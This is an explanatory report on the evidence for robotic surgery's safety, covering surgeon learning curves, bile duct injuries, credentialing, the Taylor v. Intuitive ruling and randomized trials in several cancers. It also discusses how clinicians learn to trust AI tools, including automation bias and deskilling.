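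The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The national totals are scaled up from about 84,000 patient records. By a rough calculation, the 2005 result rests on fewer than 700 keyhole operations and perhaps two dozen patients with mishaps. The researchers also compared the two kinds of surgery in each of seven years, which made it more likely that at least one year would show a difference by chance. Most surgeons who took up the robot did so after 2005, yet no later year showed a significant excess of mishaps. *Rushing to new tech can threaten patient safety* (2014) reports that Intuitive called the data misleading.

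The billing codes are another problem, because hospitals had no separate code for robotic surgery until late 2008. The share of operations recorded as keyhole surgery then jumped from 28% in 2008 to 60% in 2009. It is hard to believe that practice changed that much in a year, so many earlier robotic operations were probably recorded as open ones. Parsons and colleagues reply that such mistakes would tend to hide a difference in safety rather than create one. That is true if the mistakes were random, in which case the real harm could have been larger than they found.

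### Bile duct injuries in gallbladder surgery

Gallbladder removal offers better evidence because researchers can count one serious error. The surgeon has to cut the small duct that connects the gallbladder to the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the intestine. If the surgeon mistakes the main duct for the small one and cuts it, the patient may need major surgery to join the liver's ducts to the intestine.

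Bile duct injuries rose when surgeons took up laparoscopic gallbladder removal around 1990. SAGES (2025), an American society of keyhole surgeons, describes how the early injuries led to structured training and credentialing. Halbert, Pagkratis and colleagues, in *Beyond the learning curve*, used New York records from 2005 to 2010 to show that the injury rate had fallen to that of open surgery. Early laparoscopic patients faced a greater risk, but they got smaller wounds and a faster recovery. Most robotic patients could have had those benefits from laparoscopy, so robotic surgery offered them much less to offset any harm from surgeons' learning.

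*The Early (2009-2017) Experience with Robot-assisted Cholecystectomy in New York State*, published in 2021, compared 1,118 robotic operations with about 298,000 laparoscopic ones. Bile duct injuries occurred in 1.3% of robotic patients and 0.4% of laparoscopic patients. Other complications became less common over time in the laparoscopic group but not in the robotic one. However, the robotic patients were older and sicker, and only about 15 of them had bile duct injuries.

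*Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Kalata, Thumma and colleagues, 2023) used Medicare claims from 2010 to 2019 to compare 25,084 robotic operations with 1,001,004 laparoscopic ones. It counted only injuries that needed major repair within a year. After adjustment for age, other illnesses, diagnosis and similar factors, the injury rate was 0.7% with the robot and 0.2% with laparoscopy. Overall complication rates were almost identical.

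### Whether harder cases explain the injuries

Surgeons who favor the robot attribute the extra injuries to selection bias, because they choose it for difficult gallbladders. The Medicare study gives this explanation mixed support. Patients who had robotic surgery had slightly more chronic illnesses, but they were less likely to have an inflamed gallbladder (78% versus 88%) and more than twice as likely to have planned rather than urgent surgery.

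Kalata and colleagues also tried to address the problem with an instrumental variable, a factor that affects which treatment patients get but should not otherwise affect their results. They used the share of gallbladder removals in each patient's region that surgeons had done with the robot the year before. Patients in regions that use the robot heavily are more likely to have robotic surgery, whatever the state of their gallbladders. By this method, the injury rates were 0.4% with the robot and 0.2% without it, and the relative risk was 1.88 (confidence interval 1.14 to 2.63).

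Harder cases may therefore explain part of the original gap but probably not all of it. The method assumes that regions with many robots do not have better or worse surgeons for other reasons, and nobody can fully check this assumption. The two estimates, if applied to all the robotic patients, would mean roughly 50 to 120 extra major injuries over the ten years.

Another weakness of the claims data is that they covered only patients who stayed in the hospital or were kept for observation, while many people who have a planned gallbladder removal go home the same day. Some of the planned-surgery patients in the data may have stayed because something went wrong, which could explain the odd finding that, with both techniques, injuries were more common in planned operations than in urgent ones. Leaving out same-day patients would distort the comparison if patients were more likely to go home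 the same day after one technique than the other. The New York study avoided this problem by including outpatient surgery, and it still found more injuries with the robot.

Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues (2025) addressed the objection in *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*. They extended the Medicare data to 2021, built a model to predict each patient's risk of a bad outcome, and reported injury rates for three groups of patients divided by that risk.

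| Patient's predicted risk | Robotic | Laparoscopic |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.47% | 0.15% |
| Medium | 0.66% | 0.21% |
| High | 1.03% | 0.33% |

Low-risk robotic patients had more injuries than high-risk laparoscopic patients, which is hard to explain by case mix. But the risk model predicted complications and readmissions in general, so it could rate a frail patient as high-risk even if the gallbladder was easy to remove. The model was also built partly from length of stay, which an injury can itself prolong. The robot's relative risk was almost the same in each risk group (3.14, 3.13 and 3.11). Real data rarely match that closely, so the statistical method may have assumed a constant ratio. The study shares its data source and several researchers with the one by Kalata and colleagues, so it is not an independent confirmation.

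The best evidence on the other side comes from a study of 23,513 patients treated at the Mayo Clinic between 2014 and 2025, summarized in the American College of Surgeons' *Robotic Cholecystectomy May Reduce Bile Duct Injury in Complex Cases* (2026). The researchers had a grade for how diseased each inflamed gallbladder was, which insurance claims lack, and surgeons did use the robot more for the worse ones. Bile duct injuries occurred in 0.65% of robotic patients and 1.02% of laparoscopic patients. For acutely inflamed gallbladders, the adjusted odds of injury were about 70% lower with the robot, although the whole robotic group had only 23 injuries.

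Other studies fall in between. *Management of Iatrogenic Bile-Duct Injury After Cholecystectomy, 1995–2025* cites a comparison of matched emergency patients that found injury rates of 0.37% with the robot and 0.39% with laparoscopy. Mukadam and colleagues also describe reports by experienced robotic surgeons of major injury rates of 0.1% or less.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The Mayo researchers adjusted for each surgeon's caseload and position on the learning curve, so they estimated the robot's effect when experienced surgeons use it. The Medicare studies measured what happened as thousands of ordinary surgeons adopted it. Robotic surgery could be safer than laparoscopy when an expert operates on a badly inflamed gallbladder, and still have caused more injuries on average while it was spreading. A hospital about to start using the robot should give more weight to the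 Medicare results.

*Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy* (Sheetz, Thumma and colleagues, 2024) followed 4,443 surgeons through Medicare claims and scaled up the case counts to include younger patients. Injuries fell with experience, but the study estimated that a surgeon would need 300 to 450 robotic gallbladder removals to match the average injury rate for laparoscopic removals. During the ten years of the study, 87% of the surgeons did fewer than ten robotic removals.

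The figure of 300 to 450 operations is uncertain because so few surgeons came close to it, and those who did may have been more talented from the start. The finding that most surgeons did fewer than ten is more reliable and more worrying, because they exposed patients to the riskiest part of the learning curve and never became good at the operation.

A newer study of 379,970 Medicare patients, summarized in Feedbagel's *Study*, found that the robot's share of gallbladder surgeries rose from 9.2% in 2020 to 22.4% in 2023 and that the risk of an injury needing repair was still more than double. This may be because new surgeons keep taking up the robot, which keeps the average risk high even as each surgeon improves.

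### How many patients a learning curve harms

A simple model shows how the number of beginners affects the total harm. All the numbers in it are invented. A surgeon who has already done *n* robotic operations has this risk of a complication in the next one:

risk = 2% + 4% × exp(−*n*/40)

The risk of a complication is 6% for the first patient, 3.5% after 40 operations and 2.3% after 100, and it then settles at 2%. An expert's patients would also face a 2% risk, so any risk above that is due to the surgeon's inexperience. Over a long career, this excess adds up to about 4% × 40, or 1.6 extra complications. One surgeon would never notice so few, but 1,000 surgeons learning the operation would together cause about 1,600.

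Now suppose that patients need 10,000 robotic operations in all. The harm depends heavily on how many surgeons share them.

| Surgeons | Operations each | Extra complications |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | about 350 |
| 100 | 100 | about 150 |
| 10 | 1,000 | about 16 |

The top row resembles robotic gallbladder surgery, where most surgeons did fewer than ten operations. Limiting the early operations to a few surgeons would have prevented most of the harm in this example. It would also have produced reliable results sooner, so other surgeons could have decided whether the robot was worth learning to use.

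Concentrating the early cases in a few hospitals forces some patients to travel and gives those hospitals a monopoly. If every surgeon eventually learns the operation, concentration only postpones the harm unless later surgeons start with better skills, which training can give them. If practice on a simulator were worth 20 real operations, each surgeon in the model would cause about 1.0 extra complications instead of 1.6.

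### Training, proctoring and credentialing

Surgeons usually start with the manufacturer's course, where they practice on models, animals or cadavers. They then operate on patients under a proctor, an experienced surgeon who watches and advises. Finally, the hospital decides whether to credential them to use the robot without supervision.

Around 2008, Intuitive required two proctored operations. Harrison Medical Center in Washington State credentialed surgeons after those two, while other hospitals in the state asked for three or four. Expert witnesses in a later lawsuit testified that surgeons needed 150 to 250 operations to become confident with the robot. In the model above, two operations lower the complication risk only from 6% to 5.8%.

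More recent advice sets no fixed number of cases for learners. *Association of Upper GI Surgery of Great Britain and Ireland (AUGIS) Delphi* (Pucher, Maynard and colleagues, 2024) reports 25 recommendations that a panel of 35 surgeons agreed on by repeated voting. The panel recommended that proctoring continue until both the proctor and the learner consider the learner safe and independent, and that proctors have done at least 50 robotic cases. Learners should have regular time on the robot, start with easy cases and tell patients how experienced they are. Hospitals should record results from the start and review them.

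Most of this is sensible, and telling patients about the surgeon's experience matters most, because it lets them ask for someone else. But the panel lists gallbladder removal among the easiest operations, to be done first. It is easy in the sense that surgeons know it well, but it is also the operation in which the American studies found extra injuries, and patients already have a safe alternative. Sheetz and colleagues question whether surgeons should use it for practice. The panel was also not neutral. Its members were volunteers interested in robotic surgery, and more than half already offered it.

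### Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical

In September 2008, Scott Bildsten, a surgeon at Harrison, removed Fred Taylor's prostate with the da Vinci robot. Bildsten had done 80 to 100 open prostate removals but only two robotic ones, both with a proctor. Taylor's was his first robotic removal without one.

Intuitive advised new users to choose simple cases, but Taylor's case was not simple. His body mass index was 39, and the company recommended choosing patients below 30. It also advised against choosing patients who had had lower abdominal surgery, and Taylor had had three such operations. The instructions required tilting the patient steeply head-down, but Bildsten did not do this because of Taylor's weight. During the operation, Taylor's rectum was torn. He survived, but he was incontinent, needed a colostomy bag and could no longer walk without help. He died about four years later, and a doctor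 testified that the complications had hastened his death.

The surgeon and the hospital settled. Taylor's widow, Josette, continued the case against Intuitive, and in 2013 a jury found that the company had not been negligent in its warnings to the surgeon, Bildsten. In 2017 the Washington Supreme Court threw out that verdict and ordered a new trial. The majority opinion in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (Owens, 2017) held that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital, and that the trial judge should have told the jury so.

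Intuitive had relied on the learned intermediary doctrine, under which the maker of a drug or device can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, who is expected to pass on what matters. The court replied that a surgeon does not play this role between the manufacturer and the hospital. The hospital owns the robot and decides who may use it, so it needs to know the risks to set its credentialing rules. Owens compared this to selling an airplane, where both the airline and the pilot need the manual. The court also held that whether the warnings were adequate should be judged under strict liability, which does not require proof that the company was careless.

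The dissent argued that Taylor could not claim damages for breach of a duty owed to someone else. Washington Legal Foundation (2017), a pro-business legal group, added that the majority never explained how a warning to the hospital could realistically have helped him. This is a serious objection, because Bildsten had the warnings and operated anyway. The best answer is that a hospital that had read the warnings might have barred surgeons from taking such a patient as their first solo case, although this hospital already knew that its surgeons were going solo after two operations.

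The ruling is binding only in Washington State, and it concerns warnings. Taylor's widow had argued at trial that Intuitive also had a duty to train surgeons, but she did not bring that claim to the Supreme Court. Still, the court was right that someone other than the surgeon should decide when the surgeon is ready. The same reasoning applies to AI. A hospital that turns on a sepsis model decides which staff will see its alerts, and it cannot prepare those staff if only the developer knows when the model fails.

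### What users of AI have to learn

A surgeon learning to operate a robot has to acquire a physical skill, whereas someone learning to use AI mainly has to find out when to trust it. A radiologist may discover, for example, that a program often mistakes old scars for tumors but rarely misses a small cluster of calcium. The radiologist can use that knowledge to decide which of the program's marks to ignore and which to act on.

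A hospital with one surgical robot can train only a few surgeons at a time, but it can give an AI tool to every doctor at once. Each doctor's early mistakes with the tool may do less harm than a surgeon's with the robot, but the total harm also depends on how many doctors are learning at the same time.

Users can err by trusting the software too little or too much. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, clinicians often did not fully follow advice that experts approved of. The opposite mistake, over-reliance or automation bias, is accepting wrong output that the user could have caught.

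*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) tested how wrong AI suggestions affect radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly, and very experienced ones 82%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to about 20% and 45%, so experience protected radiologists only partly from bad advice.

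A course on AI may not be enough to keep doctors from being misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Doctors who received error-free advice from a language model scored about 85% on a set of written cases, while those whose advice had errors planted in half of the cases scored about 73%. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial didn't test whether they would have done worse without it.

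Alert fatigue makes users more likely to ignore the software. In a study of conventional electronic reminders, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a visit. AI can cause the same problem if it gives many false alarms. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) found that only about one in eight patients who triggered an alert from Epic's sepsis model had sepsis. A nurse who correctly learns from experience that most alerts are false will also respond more slowly to the real ones.

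### Colonoscopy after AI

A colonoscopy is an examination of the large intestine with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. AI can analyze the video as the doctor works and draw a box around anything that looks suspicious.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that had introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had AI. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

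Before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they began using it, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the two groups of patients were similar, the doctors had begun to miss adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found one.

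The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have caused the drop in detection. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the centers did nearly twice as many colonoscopies after the software was introduced, and tired or hurried doctors find less. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the rate before the software was introduced. Randomized trials have generally found that such software raises detection, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have had less time.

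Even so, doctors without AI did worse than might be expected. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over 2,000 examinations, so a drop in attention is more likely. Doctors who get used to a box appearing around each growth may search less actively, even on days without AI. If so, a reminder or a few sessions without AI might restore their performance quickly, whereas a lost skill would need retraining.

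People who learn with AI from the beginning may face a larger problem, because they may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this outside medicine in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 software engineers, most of them junior, to complete a task with an unfamiliar programming tool, and randomly gave half an AI assistant. On a quiz soon afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. Participants who asked the AI to explain things did better than those who had it do the work. The experiment covered a single short task, so it provides little evidence about years of medical training, but it suggests that how trainees use AI matters as well as whether they use it.

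Clinicians can also learn from AI. In an earlier study at the Penda clinics in Kenya, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) found that the first drafts of clinicians who had AI Consult triggered fewer red alerts as the weeks went by. The clinicians seemed to be learning which problems the tool would flag and correcting them in advance.

### When experience makes users less careful

Surgeons generally get better with practice on the robot, but practice with AI can improve one part of a clinician's work and damage another. In an invented example, a program finds 90% of the cancers on a set of scans, and a radiologist working alone would find 80%. A careful radiologist also finds 80% of the cancers the program misses, while one who has come to rely on it finds only 20%. The table shows the share of cancers the program and radiologist find together, and how that share changes if a new scanner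 reduces the program's own share to 70%.

| | Program finds 90% | Program finds 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Careful radiologist | 98% | 94% |
| Reliant radiologist | 92% | 76% |

While the program works well, the radiologist who relies on it still does better than the 80% that a careful radiologist would manage alone, so the hospital has no reason to worry. When the program gets worse, the same radiologist falls below 80%, and patients would have been better off without AI. The radiologist may also be faster and better at dismissing false alarms than on the first day, so ordinary measures of experience would show only improvement.

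Software updates complicate this further. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that a more accurate version of a program can make its users perform worse if it fails on cases the old version handled reliably, because users still trust it on those cases. A radiologist may therefore have to relearn when to trust a program after an update, whereas a surgeon keeps most of the skill gained from 300 operations when the hospital buys a newer robot.

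Hospitals can have clinicians work without AI on some days, as the Polish centers did, which keeps their skills in use and shows whether those skills are declining. They can also add cases with known answers, including some that the software gets wrong, to the normal workload, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto baggage scans. Both methods take time, and a patient seen on a day without AI may lose the benefit of a good tool. Hospitals should therefore use stored scans where they can, and reserve live sessions without AI for skills such as colonoscopy that they cannot test on a recording.

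## What randomized trials of robotic surgery found

Large randomized trials of robotic surgery began to report results in 2016, 15 years after the FDA cleared the da Vinci for prostate removal. On many outcomes, patients did about equally well with the robot and with the older operation. In the largest rectal cancer trial, patients had fewer recurrences after robotic surgery. Women with cervical cancer were more likely to relapse and die after keyhole surgery, some of it robotic, than after open surgery.

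By the time these results came out, many surgeons had already switched to the robot. The table shows the robot's share of three cancer operations and the year of the first results from a large trial. The prostate share comes from the English hospital data that Marcus and colleagues analyzed. The other two come from AHRQ's *Cost and Effectiveness of Surgical Robots* (2020), a brief by a US government agency for health care research.

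| Operation | Robot's share | Large trial first reported |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate removal | 62.7% (England, 2014) | 2016 |
| Bladder removal | 20.4% (US, 2013) | 2018 |
| Radical hysterectomy | 41% (US, 2015) | 2018 |

The brief also cites a review that found only 27 randomized trials of robotic operations in 30 years, most with a high or unclear risk of bias.

### Prostate removal

Urologists accepted robotic surgery well before a large trial had compared it with open surgery. In *Robotic-Assisted Laparoscopic Radical Prostatectomy*, Borden and Kozlowski (2006) already called it an accepted option for men with prostate cancer, but noted that randomized trials and long-term data were lacking.

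A team in Brisbane, Australia, started such a trial in 2010. In *Robot-assisted laparoscopic prostatectomy versus open radical retropubic prostatectomy* (2016), Yaxley, Coughlin and colleagues report randomly assigning 326 men to robotic or open surgery to remove the prostate. Many men leak urine or lose their erections after this operation. At 12 weeks, the groups had similar scores for both problems. Urinary function averaged 82.5 out of 100 with the robot and 83.8 with open surgery, and sexual function averaged 38.9 and 35.0. The scores were still similar two years after surgery.

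The robot made the operation itself easier on patients. Men in the robotic group lost about a third as much blood as men in the other group (443 milliliters against 1,338) and went home after 1.5 days instead of 3.2. But both groups took about six weeks to return to work.

The two measures of cancer control favored different operations. Cancer reached the edge of the removed tissue in 15% of the robotic group and 10% of the open group, a difference that chance could explain. By two years, however, blood tests suggested that the cancer had returned in 3% of the robotic group and 9% of the open group. This second difference was statistically significant, but the tests suggested a return in only 17 men overall, and the investigators advised caution because treatment after surgery had not followed a standard plan.

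The trial's main weakness is that it had only two surgeons. John Yaxley did the open operations and had done more than 1,500 before the trial. Geoff Coughlin did the robotic ones and had done 200. In BJU International's *It's not about the machine, stupid*, the urologist Declan Murphy argued that this gap made the comparison meaningless, because surgeons may go on improving at the robotic operation for as many as 700 cases. Murphy's colleague Daniel Moon, however, concluded that if a surgeon with 200 cases could match one with 1,500, the robot had presumably made the operation easier to do well.

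Either of them could be right, because random assignment made the two groups of patients alike but one surgeon may still have been more talented than the other. Yaxley seems to have come to favor the robot anyway. According to Murphy, he switched to it during the study and by 2016 offered it to almost all his patients.

LAP-01, a German trial, compared robotic with laparoscopic surgery. Fourteen of its 15 surgeons had done more than 150 operations by each method. *Robotic-assisted Versus Laparoscopic Surgery* (Stolzenburg, Holze and colleagues, 2021) reports on 782 men at four hospitals. The men were not supposed to know which operation they had received until three months later. This was a good precaution because they recorded their own urine leakage in a diary and might have reported less of it if they knew they had had robotic surgery. Some may have found out their assignment early, since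 nine of the 196 men assigned to laparoscopy asked to leave before surgery, compared with six of the 586 assigned to the robot.

*Robotic-assisted Versus Laparoscopic Radical Prostatectomy* (Stolzenburg, Holze and colleagues, 2022) reported that 54% of the robotic group and 46% of the laparoscopic group were continent at three months, a difference of 8.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 17). By 12 months the difference had shrunk to 3.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. Cancer results were similar in the two groups.

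Robotic surgery's advantage for erectile function lasted longer. Among 310 men who had been potent before surgery and whose surgeons had tried to spare the nearby nerves, the rate of self-reported potency was about 15% higher after robotic surgery throughout the first year. That difference would matter a lot to patients, but the researchers defined this group after the fact, so the finding needs confirmation.

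When surgeons in LAP-01 joined the bladder to the urethra, they used a continuous stitch in 98% of robotic operations and 6% of laparoscopic ones. Some of the early benefit for continence may therefore have come from the stitch. If the robot's wrist makes that stitch practical, that part of the benefit is still due to the robot. But a surgeon who can sew a continuous stitch with hand-held instruments might get the same result without the robot.

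### Rectal cancer

Rectal surgery is a good place to look for a benefit from the robot because the surgeon has to free the rectum and the fatty tissue around it from deep in the pelvis, close to nerves that control the bladder and sexual function. If the surgeon cannot do this safely with laparoscopic (keyhole) instruments, they convert to open surgery, and the patient loses much of the advantage of a keyhole operation.

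A 2012 review, *Current state of the art in laparoscopic colorectal surgery for cancer*, could cite only one published randomized trial of robotic rectal surgery, with 18 patients. ROLARR, the first large trial, was then under way. *Effect of Robotic-Assisted vs Conventional Laparoscopic Surgery on Risk of Conversion* (Jayne, Pigazzi and colleagues, 2017) reports its results for 471 patients treated by 40 surgeons in ten countries. Surgeons converted to open surgery in 8.1% of the robotic operations and 12.2% of the laparoscopic ones. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.61, with a confidence interval from 0.31 to 1.21, so the robot could have cut the odds of conversion by more than two-thirds or raised them by a fifth. Complications, deaths, bladder function and sexual function did not differ significantly either.

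The trial was so small that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers had expected surgeons to convert 25% of laparoscopic operations to open surgery, and planned to detect a drop to half that rate. But laparoscopic surgery had improved, and there were only 47 conversions in the two groups together.

The robot's extra cost was clearer. *What Do Randomised Trials Reveal About Robotic Surgery*, a 2025 review, gives average costs of $13,668 for robotic patients and $12,556 for laparoscopic ones. Those figures exclude the price and maintenance of the robot, so the full difference was larger. The average robotic operation also took 37.5 minutes longer.

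Many of the surgeons were also still learning to use the robot. They needed only ten robotic rectal operations to take part, and many hospitals had acquired their first robot shortly before joining. *Exploring and adjusting for potential learning effects in ROLARR* (Corrigan, Marshall and colleagues, 2018) estimated how the comparison between robotic and laparoscopic surgery changed with a surgeon's robotic experience. The table gives the results for a surgeon with typical laparoscopic experience. An odds ratio below 1 favors the robot.

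| Earlier robotic rectal operations | Odds ratio for conversion | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.43 to 2.17 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.27 to 1.18 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.08 to 0.84 |

In this model, the odds ratio falls by about half each time a surgeon's robotic experience doubles. The researchers planned the analysis in advance, which makes it more credible, but 47 conversions are very few for an analysis of this kind. The surgeons with the most robotic operations may also have been better suited to the robot from the start. A hospital with a new robot should still expect something like the overall ROLARR result, because its surgeons will be beginners too.

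A later Chinese trial, REAL, accepted only surgeons who had completed their learning curve. It randomized 1,240 patients with middle or lower rectal cancer at 11 experienced hospitals and analyzed 1,171 of them. The European Society of Coloproctology's *Robotic vs Laparoscopic Surgery for Middle and Low Rectal Cancer* (2026) summarizes the cancer results, which were published in 2025. The short-term results in the table come from BJS Academy's *Robotic versus laparoscopic surgery for middle and low rectal cancer (REAL)* (2023), except for conversions, which come from a 2026 review, *Comparing the Oncologic and Surgical Outcomes of Laparoscopic Versus Robotic Rectal Cancer*.

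| Outcome | Robotic | Laparoscopic |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion to open surgery | 1.7% | 3.9% |
| Cancer at or near the edge of the removed tissue | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Postoperative complications | 16.2% | 23.1% |
| Cancer back in or near the rectum within three years | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Alive and free of cancer at three years | 87.2% | 83.4% |
| Alive at three years | 94.7% | 93.0% |

Every difference except the last was statistically significant. Patients in the robotic group also had better urinary and sexual function in the months after surgery. The trial provides the best evidence so far that the robot can improve cancer control. If the effect is real, using the robot instead of laparoscopy would prevent one local recurrence for about every 42 patients.

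The recurrence result is based on few cases. By a rough calculation, about 9 robotic patients and 23 laparoscopic ones had a local recurrence. The confidence interval for the relative risk ran from 0.22 to 0.92, so the robot could have prevented most local recurrences or very few. Surgeons also knew which technique they were using, and few hospitals elsewhere have as much experience as those in the trial. In *Robotic surgery for rectal cancer in 2026*, Silva-Vaz, Cruz and Tralhão (2026) recommend the robot for these cancers in hospitals with enough experience and patients, and expert laparoscopy in others. This recommendation is reasonable because the trial tested only experts.

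Other trials do not yet provide much independent confirmation of REAL's findings. A June 2026 meta-analysis, *Resection quality and oncologic outcomes after robotic versus laparoscopic total mesorectal excision*, pooled four randomized trials with 1,952 patients, but about 60% of the patients came from REAL. Repeating REAL in Europe or North America would be more informative than further pooling.

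### Bladder cancer

Removing a bladder is a long operation with many complications, because the surgeon also has to build a new route for urine, usually from a piece of intestine. In the United States, the share of these operations done with a robot rose from 0.8% in 2008 to 20.4% in 2013. *Robot-assisted radical cystectomy versus open radical cystectomy in patients with bladder cancer* (2018) reported the results of RAZOR, the main American trial, five years later. The trial, run at 15 medical centers, tested whether robotic surgery was non-inferior to open surgery in controlling cancer.

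Two years after surgery in the RAZOR trial, 72.3% of the robotic group and 71.6% of the open group were alive without progression of their cancer. Robotic surgery met the trial's criterion for noninferiority, but the investigators had set a wide margin of 15 percentage points, and the confidence interval still allowed robotic surgery to be almost 10 points worse. RAZOR therefore ruled out a very large disadvantage, but not a smaller one that many patients would still care about.

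Surgeons in RAZOR removed the bladder with the robot, then used an ordinary incision to build the new route for urine. In iROC, a British trial that James Catto and colleagues reported in 2022, surgeons did both steps with the robot. The researchers randomized 338 patients and counted the days each spent alive and out of the hospital in the first 90 days after surgery. The median was 82 days for robotic surgery and 80 for open surgery.

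The two-day gain was modest, but some of the complications that contributed to the difference were serious. Blood clots occurred in 1.9% of the robotic group and 8.3% of the open group, and wound complications in 5.6% and 16.0%. Recurrence and death rates were similar after about a year and a half. Doing the whole operation through small cuts took longer but seems to have been worthwhile for these patients, at least in the short term.

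### Cervical cancer

Women with early cervical cancer often have a radical hysterectomy, which removes the uterus and some surrounding tissue. Keyhole surgery became more common for this operation because women lost less blood and recovered faster. The LACC trial, which Pedro Ramirez and colleagues reported in 2018, compared keyhole surgery with open surgery in 631 women. The investigators stopped enrollment early because more women in the keyhole group were relapsing and dying.

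After four and a half years, 86.0% of the keyhole group and 96.5% of the open group were alive without a recurrence. The keyhole group's risk of recurrence or death was 3.74 times the open group's. Overall survival after three years was also lower in the keyhole group, at 93.8% against 99.0%. The reason is uncertain. The instrument surgeons use to move the uterus during keyhole surgery may squeeze out cancer cells, or the tumor may touch the inside of the abdomen when the surgeon cuts it free.

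Only about 16% of the women who had keyhole surgery in LACC had it with the robot, too few to show whether robotic surgery shared the problem. Colacurci, Bifulco and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Surgery in Gynecology*, make the same point and note that the trial did not compare robotic with laparoscopic surgery.

Still, an observational study published alongside LACC gives good reason to worry about robotic surgery. Alexander Melamed and colleagues compared American women who had keyhole or open surgery for early cervical cancer. About four in five of the keyhole operations were robotic. Within four years, 9.1% of the keyhole group had died, compared with 5.3% of the open group. The women were not randomly assigned to a type of surgery, but the results agree with LACC's, so robotic surgery is unlikely to be entirely free of the added risk.

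Researchers designed two further trials, RACC and ROCC, to compare robotic with open surgery for this cancer. Colacurci and colleagues, who searched the literature up to March 2026, still treat LACC as the pivotal trial, and open surgery remains the standard for this operation. Changing that standard would require survival results from a robot-specific trial. Good results on bleeding or complications would not be enough, because keyhole surgery already had those.

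### How well early results predicted later ones

Across these three trials, short-term results were a poor guide to cancer control. In REAL, robotic patients had cleaner tissue edges and later had fewer recurrences. But in the Brisbane trial, the group with slightly worse edges had fewer signs of recurrence, and in the cervical cancer trial, the group that recovered faster had worse survival.

Early results are more useful for surgery that doesn't involve cancer, because most problems appear within weeks or months. For hysterectomies in women without cancer, Colacurci and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than a million women, much of it based on observational studies. Robotic surgery had clear short-term advantages over open surgery, but its main consistent advantage over laparoscopy was a hospital stay about three hours shorter.

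### Why the trials came so late

Neither the FDA nor insurers had required randomized trials of the robot, so the trials depended on researchers interested enough to start them and on independent funders. A cancer charity in Queensland paid for the Brisbane trial. British public funders agreed to support ROLARR in 2009, nine years after the da Vinci's main clearance.

Recruitment was also difficult because patients had heard that the robot was better. The LAP-01 investigators assigned three men to the robot for every one assigned to laparoscopy, since most German patients preferred the robot and might have refused to take part if the odds were even. A Korean trial of rectal surgery, COLRAR, closed early with 295 patients because recruitment was slow. ROLARR, however, recruited so well that it enrolled 471 patients instead of the planned 400.

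Surgeons also had a fair reason to delay trials. A trial that starts when most of them are beginners may make a good technique look bad, as ROLARR perhaps did. If it starts after they have become experts, many will no longer be willing to let chance decide which operation a patient gets.

The ROLARR trial received its funding when the da Vinci Si was new, but by the time its results came out in 2017, hospitals were buying the Si's successor, the Xi. Differences between the two robots probably affect cancer recurrence much less than differences between surgeons do, though.

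The British health economist Martin Buxton observed in 1987 that it is always too early to evaluate a new technology rigorously, until suddenly it is too late. Early on, supporters can say that the device is unfinished and its users are inexperienced. Later, hospitals have bought it, patients ask for it, and withholding it seems unfair.

There is usually a period when a trial of a device is possible, although Buxton's point is sometimes taken as a reason to give up on such trials. In 2006, for example, English surgeons still did few of their prostate removals with the robot. A trial begun then would have had some surgeons with experience and many patients without a firm preference. It would have had to follow surgeons as they improved, and its first results might have made the robot look worse than it was. Even so, urologists would have had randomized evidence years earlier, while many hospitals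 were still deciding whether to buy one.

### The argument over observational evidence

Intuitive argues that official assessments of its robot rely too much on randomized trials. The company and a consultancy, Alira Health, brought together 14 physicians, economists and policymakers to review 98 assessments from 25 countries. According to Intuitive, the panel agreed that many assessments leave out a growing body of data from routine care and include only randomized trials, which are often small and may not reflect ordinary practice. The panel also objected to studies that mix surgeons at different points on the learning curve, and to assessments that charge a robot's whole price to one type of operation when several departments share the robot.

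Some of these complaints are justified. ROLARR mixed beginners with experts, and its result seems to have depended on that mix. It would also be a mistake to charge the full price of a shared robot to rectal surgery alone. Intuitive has money at stake. According to AHRQ, Washington State decided not to pay extra for robotic operations after a 2012 review of the evidence.

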